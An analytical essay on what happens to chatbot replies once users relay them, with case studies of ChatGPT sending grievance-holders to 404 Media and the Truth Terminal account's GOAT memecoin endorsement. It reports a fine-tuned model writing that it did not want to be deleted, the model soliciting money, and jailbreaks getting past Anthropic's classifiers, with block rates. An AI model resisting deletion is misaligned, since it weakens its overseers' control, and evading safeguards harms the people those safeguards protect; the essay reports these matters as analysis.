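# When people pass on what an AI says: relayed messages and the limits of output filtering

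## How a chatbot's words leave the developer's channel

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), check much of what their models write and can withhold replies that break their rules. Once a reply reaches the user, these companies have little control over what happens to it. The user may paste it into an email, post a picture of it, sign it as their own work or follow its advice, any of which can affect people who never opened the chatbot. The benefit of filtering replies therefore depends partly on what users do with the ones that get through.

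The *developer's channel* is the set of interfaces (an app, a website, a connection for other companies' software) through which a developer serves its model and can filter, log or stop its replies. A person *relays* a model's output when they choose to carry it beyond that channel by copying, posting, sending or acting on it. The *first reader* is the user who receives the reply from the model, and a *second reader* is anyone who receives it from that user.

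### What the developer controls

The developer first controls what a chatbot says through training. It trains the model on a large body of text and then reinforces the kinds of reply it wants, so that habits such as refusing to write a threat are in place before anyone uses the chatbot. The developer also writes rules, some to guide the training and others to go into a system prompt, a set of instructions that it adds to each conversation and that the user normally does not see.

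An *output filter* is a separate check, usually another model, that blocks or changes a reply before the first reader sees it. That model is typically a classifier, which estimates how likely the reply is to belong to a forbidden category and blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold. OpenAI runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When these systems detect a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six chatbot services, including ChatGPT, Claude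 and Gemini. All six mentioned automated filtering, but none gave details of the method.

A filter of this kind checks one reply to one reader, though it may take earlier turns of the conversation into account. It cannot predict whether the reader will close the window or forward the text to ten newsrooms, and it does not aggregate the model's replies to thousands of other people that week.

Account bans work more slowly and take more context into account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers assess flagged activity in context, and the company aims to revoke access immediately when they find an offence that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts. Google sends a notice after a confirmed violation and may restrict the account after repeated ones, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google looks for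 signs of misuse that include the use of generated content in scams. But the scam itself may well take place in someone else's inbox, so Google has to rely on what the user typed beforehand and anything a victim reports.

The last control is the terms of use, a contract that every user accepts. *Open-weight models* have no developer's channel, because anyone can download the model's files and run it on their own machine, with or without a filter.

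### Four ways of relaying

When a user pastes a chatbot's reply verbatim into a message, the recipient doesn't see the question that prompted it, any caveats from earlier in the conversation, or the notice on the page that the chatbot can make mistakes. Unless the sender mentions the chatbot, the recipient also isn't told that it wrote the text. The developer still has the conversation in its logs, but they don't show whether the user sent the text to anyone. Sometimes the request reveals that the text is meant for someone else, as when a user asks for an email to a named person.

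Users can post a chatbot's reply as a screenshot or a shared link. A screenshot usually keeps the look of the chatbot, so readers can tell where the words came from, but the user can crop out the prompt that led to a startling answer. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) describes a Twitter post that was shared as a screenshot on Instagram and then as another screenshot on Facebook. It notes that such images also move through private messaging, where outsiders can hardly trace them. The paper deals with social media posts, but a chatbot's reply is just as easy to capture. The paper also lists keeping evidence of deleted posts as a motive for sharing screenshots. A shared link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's own site, including the prompts. Anyone who opens a shared chat can report it, and OpenAI can disable the sharing of specific content, but this doesn't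 affect screenshots that people have already taken.

**Editing and signing.** A user may edit a chatbot's text and present it as their own, so the second reader weighs it as a person's testimony or expertise. Each edit also makes it harder for the developer to match the published text to its logs. The company Featured runs platforms that pass journalists' requests for expert comment to people who want to be quoted. *How journalists feel about citing AI-generated PR, according to data* reports that these platforms received 1,394,740 pitches between June 2025 and July 2026, and that Pangram Labs flagged about 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector that produced this figure, and some of the pitches probably came from services that answer requests automatically, with no person choosing to send each one. The count also leaves out AI-written pitches that a person reworked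 before sending. The same article describes Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist who probably does not exist, whose AI-written quotes appeared more than 30 times in outlets such as *Forbes* and *Glamour*.

A user can also act on a chatbot's advice without passing on any of its text. Other people then see only the action, such as a complaint, a purchase or a resignation letter, and not the advice or any warning that came with it. The developer has a record of the advice but learns the outcome only if the user comes back and describes it. People can also spend money because of what an AI says, as in 2024, when traders bought a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) that an AI-run account named Truth Terminal had promoted.

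### ChatGPT and the journalists' inbox

A small case from October 2026 shows several of these ways at once, in unusual detail because one of the users shared his conversation. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, received an email from a man in Russia whose Instagram account had been banned. The man said he had lost 13 years of photos, videos and memories. He suspected an error by automated moderation and asked Koebler to investigate and ask Meta, Instagram's owner, for an explanation. The email looked AI-generated, so Koebler asked the man whether he had used ChatGPT. The man replied with a link to the whole exchange.

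The man had first asked ChatGPT, in Russian, how he could get his account back, and it described Instagram's standard automated review. A few turns later he asked whether he could email Meta, and ChatGPT answered that he probably could not. Later it suggested that he contact Russian and international journalists, saying that he had lost years of personal memories, not just a profile. It listed several outlets, including 404 Media, for which it gave areas of interest and Koebler's address. It then wrote, in English, the email that the man sent.

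He was one of many. Koebler (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* that the site had received dozens of plainly AI-written tips over a few months, a good number of them apparently pasted into an email by a real person. An Italian painter locked out of professional Meta accounts attached a dossier of nine screenshots and confirmed that ChatGPT had suggested contacting the site. Somebody whose iPhone had lost its Verizon signal wrote to Koebler, three colleagues and seven other news organisations to ask for an independent investigation. One man sent an email written by his ChatGPT assistant, "Captain NORBERTA", complaining that the assistant was unreliable. He attached a press release and an evidence appendix.

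Nothing in the Russian man's conversation resembled fraud, harassment or any other category that an output filter looks for. The chatbot gave ordinary help by explaining how Instagram reviews bans, and it was candid that Meta probably could not be reached by email. Suggesting the press to someone with a grievance is lawful and sometimes wise, and a reporter's work address is there for people to write to. The draft was a polite letter that set out the man's own complaint. The trouble was that the chatbot treated a routine lockout as a news story, and did so with many users until their messages filled one newsroom's inboxes. A filter that reads one reply at a time cannot detect that repetition.

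A stricter rule would not help much either. OpenAI could block every draft addressed to a journalist, but Koebler writes that some of the AI-written tips are of legitimate public concern and that he is glad to have them. OpenAI could instead search its logs for an address that turns up too often, and then retrain the model or change its instructions. Those steps rely on OpenAI's control over the model and don't involve the filter.

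404 Media reviewed only a handful of conversations, though all the senders it asked said a chatbot had led them to the site. *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the outlet had no sample from which to estimate how often ChatGPT makes such referrals. For Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice*, Amanda Caswell tried three similar problems (a locked Instagram account, an iPhone stuck in SOS mode and a lost Apple ID), and ChatGPT never mentioned a journalist. Caswell thought OpenAI might already have fixed the fault. Her prompts also differed from the Russian man's conversation, which could explain the result. She asked for troubleshooting and got it, whereas he had already been through the standard answers and was looking for somebody to write to.

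### What the terms of use ask of the person who publishes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users publish what their models write. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output as far as the law allows. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) assign any rights Anthropic has in the output to the user, if the user follows the terms. Google (2026) does not claim to own generated content. When it introduced that clause in 2024, it gave the example of a user publishing a poem by Gemini in a book without needing a licence from Google, according to 9to5Google's *Google updates Terms of Service for 2024* (2024).

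Users take on responsibility for a chatbot's output along with the rights to it. OpenAI requires them to check output for accuracy and appropriateness before sharing it. Anthropic tells them not to rely on output without independently confirming it, and forbids them from relying on it to buy or sell securities.

On authorship the companies differ:

| Developer | Rule on passing off AI text as human |
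|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users may not represent output as human-generated when it was not |
| Google | Users may not mislead others into thinking that a human created AI content |
| Anthropic | Users may not use outputs to deceive any person; the list of forbidden uses has no separate rule on labelling |

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower than its general terms because it forbids claiming that content was created solely by a human only when the aim is to deceive. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which the *Terms of Use* make binding, has the most demanding rules. People who post ChatGPT's replies on social media must review each one by hand, attribute it to their own name or company, and mark it as AI-generated in a way that no user could reasonably miss. The policy's sample disclosure for authors still names GPT-3, a model from 2020.

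It is hard to say whether the Russian man broke any of these rules. He signed a letter that ChatGPT had written in the first person, ready for him to send, but not mentioning a drafting aid may not amount to claiming human authorship. The sharing policy covers posts and publications and does not mention private emails.

OpenAI may suspend a user's account if the user breaks its rules or if their use of the service could harm other people, and Google reserves a similar power. Either company would first have to learn of the breach, which happens outside its channel. The second reader is best placed to notice it but has no standing under the contract. Google states that its terms create no legal rights for anyone besides the user and itself.

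Pandit and colleagues object to the whole arrangement. In all six sets of terms, the provider disclaims liability for outputs and the user accepts it, although the user cannot inspect the model or the filter and can only reword the prompt. Their objection is strong when the user cannot see the fault, as with a copied passage or a plausible invented fact. It is much weaker against the duty to label, which a user can meet in one sentence.

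### Where control might lie

There are four views on how much filtering a model's direct replies achieves once people choose to pass those replies on. They differ over where control lies.

One view is that filtering at the source is still the main control, because nobody can relay a reply that the first reader never received. Another is that filters can't reach relayed messages, and replies that look harmless individually can do damage once people copy, combine and repeat them. A third is that the spread depends on the people who relay replies, since they choose what to pass on and what not to. The fourth is that control belongs with the platforms that carry relayed messages and the people who receive them and decide whether to believe them.

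## The Truth Terminal account and the GOAT memecoin

In 2024 traders acting on an AI's words put a paper value of more than $1 billion on a coin that a stranger had issued for less than $2. The case is useful for comparing these four views because the words passed through two models, one man's selection and a social network before the traders saw them. The man was Andy Ayrey, a digital consultant from New Zealand, whose account on X (formerly Twitter) goes by Truth Terminal or Terminal of Truths. People took nearly all the steps that moved money, though the account is often described as an AI that made itself rich.

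### Two copies of Claude and a mock religion

Ayrey opened a website called Infinite Backrooms on 19 March 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. Two instances of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote to each other there endlessly with no person in the conversation, connected by a script Ayrey had written. According to *Truth Terminal*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the case, he prompted the models to let their imagination run free, assured them that they were in a safe environment, and gave them a "safeword", Ctrl+C, the keystroke that stops a running program. He also promised to step in if things became dangerous, but he never did.

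The models wrote everything that followed. They discussed the meaning of life, drew pictures with keyboard characters, and sometimes talked about goatse, an obscene photograph that people on the early web tricked one another into opening. One instance announced a "great goatse of gnosis" in capital letters, and the joke grew into a religion. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* puts the dialogues at 9,000 unsupervised messages. From these, Ayrey picked out a few conversations that interested him, including the ones about goatse.

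Accounts conflict on whether Ayrey altered Claude itself. The reconstruction states that he *fine-tuned* it, meaning that he trained the existing model further on chosen texts, in this case from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive humour. Blockworks does not mention fine-tuning. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, writes of a "modified version" of Claude Opus, and Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, of a "liberated" one. Anthropic did not publish the files that make up Opus, so Ayrey could not have retrained it on his own machine. More likely he changed only the prompt and the settings. The reconstruction also reports that he raised the temperature, which makes a model choose improbable words more often. A customer can change this setting without retraining the model.

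If that is right, the model in the Backrooms was the one Anthropic had trained, replying through Anthropic's own channel, and that training did not prevent the goatse religion.

On 20 April Ayrey published a paper about the religion, *When AIs Play God(se)*, which he wrote with an instance of Claude Opus that had taken no part in the dialogues. Its letterhead read "Department of Divine Shitposting". The paper coined the word "LLMtheism" for religions that language models make up, and used the Goatse Gospel as its case study.

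### From Claude's words to Llama's habits

Ayrey then fine-tuned a second model on this material, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. Sources put the training data at around 500, but in different units. The reconstruction gives about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper, Ayrey told Agnew that the data came to "maybe 500 megabytes", and MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* gives more than 500 pages. Several sources name the base model as Llama 3.1. Meta released that version in late July 2024, when the X account was already five weeks old, so either Ayrey started with an earlier Llama or the sources have the version wrong.

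Fine-tuning a model on Claude's replies is an unusual way to relay them, because it passes on a tendency to write more messages of the same kind, whereas pasting a reply into an email passes on one message. Ayrey put that tendency into a Llama model that he could run wherever he liked. Anthropic could still have closed his access to Claude, but that would not have affected the Llama model.

According to Lazar, the model was trained on Ayrey's conversations with Claude. Ayrey told Agnew that when he first turned it on, it wrote to him in his own style. It also wrote that it did not want him to delete it.

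### The X account and Andreessen's bitcoin

The account opened on 17 June 2024. Ayrey's software showed the model a simulated computer terminal, and the model posted by typing a command followed by the text. The software also showed the model a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages, so strangers could influence what it wrote next.

For almost three weeks the account posted musings and jokes that didn't mention goatse. On 5 July it posted that 4chan was now its main source of new information. Three days later an X user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later it replied, mentioning goatse for the first time, and from then on it posted about goatse constantly.

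*Truth Terminal*, the reconstruction, calls this the behaviour of a sleeper agent, a model that hides some behaviour until something triggers it. A simpler explanation is that Ayrey had trained the model on texts about goatse, and a question with related wording made the subject more likely to come up. He also helped decide which posts went out, so the date of the first goatse post partly depends on when he approved one.

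Around the same time, Ayrey posted an image of the model's message to him about what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, noticed the post, wrote "FREE @truth_terminal" on 8 July and began a public exchange with the account. The model's replies included requests for a processor of its own, money for "AI tunings", some financial security and a token of appreciation for its creator. Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin.

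Andreessen asked where to send the bitcoin, and the model produced an address that did not exist. According to MDZ, Ayrey noticed, set up a real wallet and corrected the post; otherwise the money would have been lost for good. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that Andreessen later described the payment as a no-strings research grant to both the account and Ayrey. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* says more bluntly that Andreessen knew he was paying a man who controlled the bot, modified its code and could shut it down at any moment. The first expense was $1,000 paid to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

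### A stranger's coin and a twelve-minute endorsement

Anyone can issue a coin on Pump.fun, a website that runs on the Solana blockchain. By October hundreds of people had spent months promoting their own coins to Truth Terminal, hoping it would mention them. The model's replies to Andreessen had included a plan to launch a cryptocurrency, but in the three months after the grant it posted about a coin only once.

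On the evening of 10 October the model wrote about a creature it called Goatseus Maximus, adding that it would keep doing so until it had brought the creature into existence. About an hour later an X user linked the account to a new coin of that name, GOAT for short. A Pump.fun user known only as @EZX7c1 had issued the coin, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. Several people replied to the account with the coin's address and the words "Manifestation complete".

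Ayrey then asked Truth Terminal himself, at 1:16 a.m. on 11 October, whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. At 1:28 the account posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" and called the coin a funny meme that had people excited. The model wrote those words, but only after its followers had told it about the coin and its operator had asked for its opinion. The question invited a yes, because the model was trained on goatse and the coin was named after its own goatse joke. It was not the only influence, though. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin*, the account had already called Goatseus Maximus a great meme on 10 October and said it was happy to see it take off.

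CoinDesk also reports that Ayrey said in July that he approved the account's posts before publication. If he still did so in October, he both asked for the endorsement and approved the post containing it.

Traders then offered the account free coins and asked for a Solana address. Lazar writes that the account replied with its own wallet address. MDZ reports that Ayrey created the wallet, published its address and gave the model no access to the wallet. Both versions can be true if the model posted an address that Ayrey had supplied.

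### The price

GOAT had a market capitalisation of about $1.8 million just before Truth Terminal endorsed it and $300 million five days later. The order of events suggests that the endorsement mattered, and Blockworks suggests that it gave traders a reason to pick this coin out of millions. A coin launched shortly before in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, did not take off. Ten days after endorsing GOAT, Truth Terminal briefly endorsed a coin named Russell, which rose 30% within hours.

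The size of the rise owes more to the traders. A coin named after Moo Deng, a baby pygmy hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, was worth $90 million that week with no AI involved, so much of GOAT's rise was ordinary memecoin trading. GOAT also gained from a false story. On 15 October an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had paid an AI that had now "spawned" a coin worth $150 million. Other users took this to mean that the AI had created the coin, and repeated it. DL News reported that the price had doubled by the end of that day, while Protos reported a value of $150 million on Monday and $225 million on Tuesday, a 50% rise. Ayrey publicly corrected the story, explaining that someone else had made the coin and tagged Truth Terminal's account, which then endorsed it.

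On 20 October the account misspelled "groups" as "grouops", and followers decided that a person must be writing the posts because an AI would not make such an error. They sold their GOAT, and the price fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling worsens the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it reads. The price soon recovered most of the loss. This is good evidence that buyers cared who wrote the posts, since nothing else about the coin had changed.

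GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. CryptoRank's *Goatseus Maximus* lists its peak market capitalisation as $1.36 billion. By 4 September 2025 it had fallen to $78.8 million, according to MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (GOAT)* (2025). Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* lists one GOAT at about one cent on 24 November 2026 and the whole supply at $10.2 million, a fall of more than 99% from the peak.

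### Why market capitalisation is not money received

Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in circulation. Because it values every coin at the price of the few that were just traded, it can rise by far more than the total amount buyers have paid.

Suppose a coin has a supply of 1 billion and trades in a single automated pool that holds 10 million coins and $10,000. Such pools commonly set the price by dividing dollars by coins, which gives $0.001 here, and require each trade to keep the product of the two quantities constant. The coin's market capitalisation is therefore $1 million. A buyer now pays in $4,142 and takes out about 2.93 million coins, leaving the pool with $14,142 and 7.07 million coins. The price is now $0.002, so a purchase of about $4,000 has raised the market capitalisation, the coin's apparent value, from $1 million to $2 million.

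The same arithmetic works against sellers. Suppose someone owns another 10 million coins, and their holdings now appear to be worth $20,000. If they sell all of them into the pool, they receive only about $8,280, and the price drops to about $0.00034. The market capitalisation falls to roughly $343,000, although only about $8,280 has left the pool.

GOAT's market is larger than this, but it has the same kind of gap. On the day in November 2026 when its market capitalisation was $10.2 million, its Solana trading pools held about $523,000, part of it in GOAT itself, and a day's trading there came to $52,000. Exchanges such as OKX and Bybit offer more buyers, but not nearly enough for every holder to sell at the quoted price. The fall from $1.36 billion does not measure what traders lost, because most of that sum never changed hands.

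### The wallet, the foundation and the account in 2026

The claim that Truth Terminal became a millionaire rests on the same kind of multiplication. Its wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, which was worth more than $1 million once the price reached $0.52. Ayrey disclosed that he held another 1.25 million. The two holdings made up about 0.3% of the supply, and according to Blockworks, all of these tokens were gifts. IQ.wiki (2024) records that Ayrey said he had not traded GOAT and promised not to trade on what he knew of the project's inner workings.

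Estimates of the wallet's highest value differ. MDZ gives $66 million, at about the time of GOAT's peak. Index.vn gives about $40 million six months after Andreessen's grant, so the two figures may describe different dates. At $1.36 a coin, the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT were worth only $2.6 million, so nearly all the rest must have been other coins that people had sent, many of them hoping for an endorsement. These coins were just as hard to turn into cash. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes one such gift, worth over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later that day. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports that Ayrey sold much of the wallet's Fartcoin, another memecoin, through a private deal to avoid crashing the market.

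In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the project's intellectual property. According to Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (2025), the foundation can hire staff and buy computer chips, and Ayrey aimed to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity" that year. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes the foundation as temporary, until the AI could run itself, but it was still in place in mid-2026. MDZ identifies it as Truth Collective, a non-profit that looks after the assets because no legal system lets an AI own them.

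The X account had about 250,000 followers by then. According to The Grid's directory entry *Truth Terminal*, the project was still active and was developing Loria, software for running groups of AI agents together with people.

### How much Ayrey decided

Descriptions of the account range from full autonomy to close supervision. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) calls it an autonomous chatbot that produces its content independently. The reconstruction also describes it as posting on its own. CoinDesk and Blockworks report that Ayrey approved posts before they appeared. Lazar says the model could post anything, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. In DL News, Ayrey said, in effect, that he hardly intervened. He watched the account in case it wrote something racist, and had deleted only two posts, both of which showed the goatse photograph.

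Ayrey insists that the model "writes all of its own tweets" and that he puts no messages into its prompts. He also told Agnew that he selects among branches, meaning alternative continuations of the text, finds the salient parts and steers towards novelty. These statements can both be true, because the model can write every post while Ayrey chooses among them. A count of deleted posts is therefore a poor measure of how much he filtered, since it leaves out every draft he passed over.

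Choosing which drafts to publish gives a person considerable power over what a model appears to say, even if they write none of it. Suppose a model praises a certain coin in one draft out of 20, and its operator reads 50 drafts. The chance that at least one of them praises the coin is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An operator who publishes that draft can truthfully say the model wrote it, but readers would be wrong to think the model usually writes such things. Blockworks suspected something of this kind in the exchange with Andreessen, and guessed that Ayrey had nudged the account towards him.

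The model also influenced Ayrey, who told Agnew that, by being funny and hard to forget, it had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls him "the agent's agent". The model could not sign a transaction or open a wallet, so Ayrey did these things for it after consulting it. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* recounts that even the coin's website, which Ayrey credited to the model, needed a person to get through the registrar's security check and repair a fault. Many people tried to trick the model into sending them its money, but Lazar points out that this was futile because any payment had to go through Ayrey.

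Lazar's phrase fits Ayrey's role with the wallet but slightly understates his role in the posts. An agent carries out a principal's wishes, but Ayrey had chosen the training texts and helped choose among the outputs. He also had a stake in the result, since his own GOAT was worth over $800,000 by late October 2024. He said he deliberately kept that holding low so that greed would not capture him, which was a sensible precaution but depended entirely on his own restraint.

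### What each filter stopped

| Filter | What it stopped | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training of Claude Opus | Nothing that any account records | The goatse dialogues and help with the paper |
| A developer's filter on Llama | Nothing, because Ayrey ran the model outside Meta's channel | Everything |
| Ayrey's selection | Any racist drafts, whatever else he passed over, and two pictures that he deleted after posting | Sexual jokes, requests for money and the endorsement |
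| X's rules | Nothing that any account records | The same posts, and later a scam on Ayrey's own account |

The first row shows where a developer could have made the most difference. An obscenity filter on Claude's replies would probably have cut off the goatse dialogues in March 2024. Ayrey would then have had no Goatse Gospel to write about, and his Llama model would have been unlikely to produce Goatseus Maximus. But Anthropic would have needed a reason to block a crude joke between two chatbots, which at first only people who sought it out would read. Nothing in the joke suggested that a coin would follow seven months later. Ayrey could also have tried the same experiment with another company's model or started with an open-weight one.

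The endorsement was even less likely to trigger a filter. It was a short, clean and accurate statement that the account liked a coin and that people were excited about it. A filter could have blocked it only with a rule against promoting investments, and only Ayrey, who had asked the question, could have applied one. X allows labeled adult content, and many accounts there regularly promote coins.

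X's rules forbid fraud, but they did not prevent it here. On 28 October 2024, a hacker took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fraudulent coin, drawing in $400,000 of purchases. The hacker needed access to Ayrey's followers to do this, but not to his model.

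## The view that filtering at the source still does most of the work

Blocking Claude's goatse dialogues would probably have prevented the GOAT coin, and the case for filtering at the source applies the same reasoning to any unwanted reply. Nobody can relay a reply that the first reader never received, so one block prevents every later copy, including screenshots in private messages that moderators would never have found. A platform that removes a reply after publication has to find each copy separately, and by then some people have read it.

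The developer also has more information than anyone who receives the reply later, because it has the prompt and the account's record as well. Suppose a user asks for 50 complaints about a proposed bus lane, each in the voice of a different resident. The plan is obvious from the request, but each complaint looks like an ordinary opinion once it reaches the council.

This view can hold with an imperfect filter, but only if the replies the filter misses are not the ones people most want to pass on, and few users get the same text elsewhere after a refusal.

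### Written rules on influence

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses influence at the source. Its red lines apply to every deployment of OpenAI's models, and one of them prohibits using the models for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. The *Model Spec* also gives later amplification as a reason to get the first reply right. The possible model errors it lists include damaging falsehoods about a person that may then spread on social media.

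A more specific rule, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The rule depends on the audience rather than the topic, so a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate to give to a general audience. It may not write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts that stirs up young British adults by stressing their economic anxieties.

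One of the document's examples deals with relaying almost directly. A user who describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him, because the description may not be of the user, who could be collecting arguments to use on someone else. OpenAI wrote this rule to protect that other person, though it means an honest user who wants a personal answer won't get one.

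OpenAI also has a rule close to the one that would have stopped the GOAT endorsement. If a user asks whether to buy a stock, the model should give information and decline to give direct advice. This is a default that a company building its own chatbot on the model can change.

These rules leave a gap because the model may write a speech for a general audience, which a user may then send to a million people. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* cover that case by contract, prohibiting both generating and distributing campaign messages at scale, but a filter can't tell from one speech how many people will receive it. OpenAI says spam and scams are difficult to address through model behaviour for a similar reason, since the violation lies in how people use the content afterwards. It deals with them mainly "at a system level", which includes monitoring for unusual activity and acting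 on reports.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

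Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* states a general preference for good values and judgment over strict rules, and reserves firm rules mostly for cases where errors would be very harmful or where the lack of a rule would invite manipulation. This approach suits political persuasion in one respect, because whether a text is manipulative often depends on details that no rule covers. The constitution also acknowledges that this approach makes the model's behavior harder for outsiders to predict and evaluate.

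A written rule only helps if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers by having one model judge whether another's replies met a developer's published standards. GPT-4.1 met OpenAI's standards 79% of the time on average, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's. Each judge came from the same company as the model it judged, so the scores may be too high. Both models are also well out of date.

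Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 are higher. *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to election prompts 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Anthropic also ran simulated multi-turn conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, with fake personas and invented content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. The lower scores matter more here, because people who run such operations intend to spread what the model gives them. Those scores measure the model's own behaviour and leave out the monitoring that Anthropic adds once a model is in use.

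### Block rates and false alarms

The best published figures for output filters concern weapons. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude against a set of advanced jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% succeeded with no filter and 4.4% succeeded with classifiers added. The filter therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that got past Claude's training, and these were harder cases than a filter would ordinarily handle.

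That first system raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes its two-stage successor. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it writes). Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which assesses the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The new system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the compute used.

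A rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals in every million exchanges. If only 50 of those million exchanges were dangerous, and the filter caught them all, nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. This always happens when harms are rare, but it is tolerable here because the mistakes annoy very few users.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Amazon researchers soon found a way past its safeguards on hacking, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% applies to one known technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to block, so it can't be used to estimate what share of unknown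 techniques the classifier would block.

Anthropic filtered even more broadly in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and diverted to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests these diversions lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. But more than 95% of sessions involved no diversion, according to an early Anthropic figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, which cut the diversions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The later Fable 5.1 sets off fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic still expects its safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

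These filters target weapons, biology and hacking, and a filter for manipulation might not work as well. A developer can block nearly all biology for two months with little disruption because most people rarely ask about it. But persuasion is common in cover letters, adverts, sermons, complaints and school essays, so a manipulation filter with as wide a safety margin would block a lot of ordinary writing. The 99% filter in the arithmetic below is therefore optimistic when the unwanted replies are political or manipulative.

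### What relaying does to the arithmetic

The number of times people read an unwanted reply after somebody relays it is a product of four quantities:

exposures = unwanted replies × share not blocked × chance of being passed on × average readers

"Unwanted" means whatever the developer is trying to stop, and the average includes everyone who sees any copy of a relayed reply. The formula counts readings, whether or not the reader believes the reply.

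As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model would write 1,000,000 unwanted replies in some period, users pass on 0.1% of the replies they receive, and each relayed reply reaches 500 readers. Without a filter, users relay 1,000 replies, which leads to 500,000 exposures. A filter that blocks 99% leaves 10,000 replies, of which users relay ten, and exposures fall to 5,000.

| Assumption | Exposures without a filter | Exposures with a 99% filter | Reduction |
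|---|---|---|---|
| Users pass on missed and blocked kinds of reply equally often | 500,000 | 5,000 | 100-fold |
| Missed replies are ten times likelier to be passed on | 545,000 | 50,000 | about 11-fold |
| Users get 20% of blocked replies from another model | 500,000 | 104,000 | about 5-fold |
| Both of the last two | 545,000 | 149,000 | under 4-fold |

Relaying by itself leaves the filter's proportional effect unchanged. The chance that a reply is passed on and the average number of readers multiply both totals in the first row, so they cancel when the totals are compared. If each relayed reply reached 5,000 people instead of 500, there would be 5 million exposures without the filter and 50,000 with it, which is still a hundredfold cut. The filter would then prevent 4.95 million exposures instead of 495,000. The best argument that people who doubt filters have to answer is that more relaying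 increases the value of each block as well as the harm from each miss.

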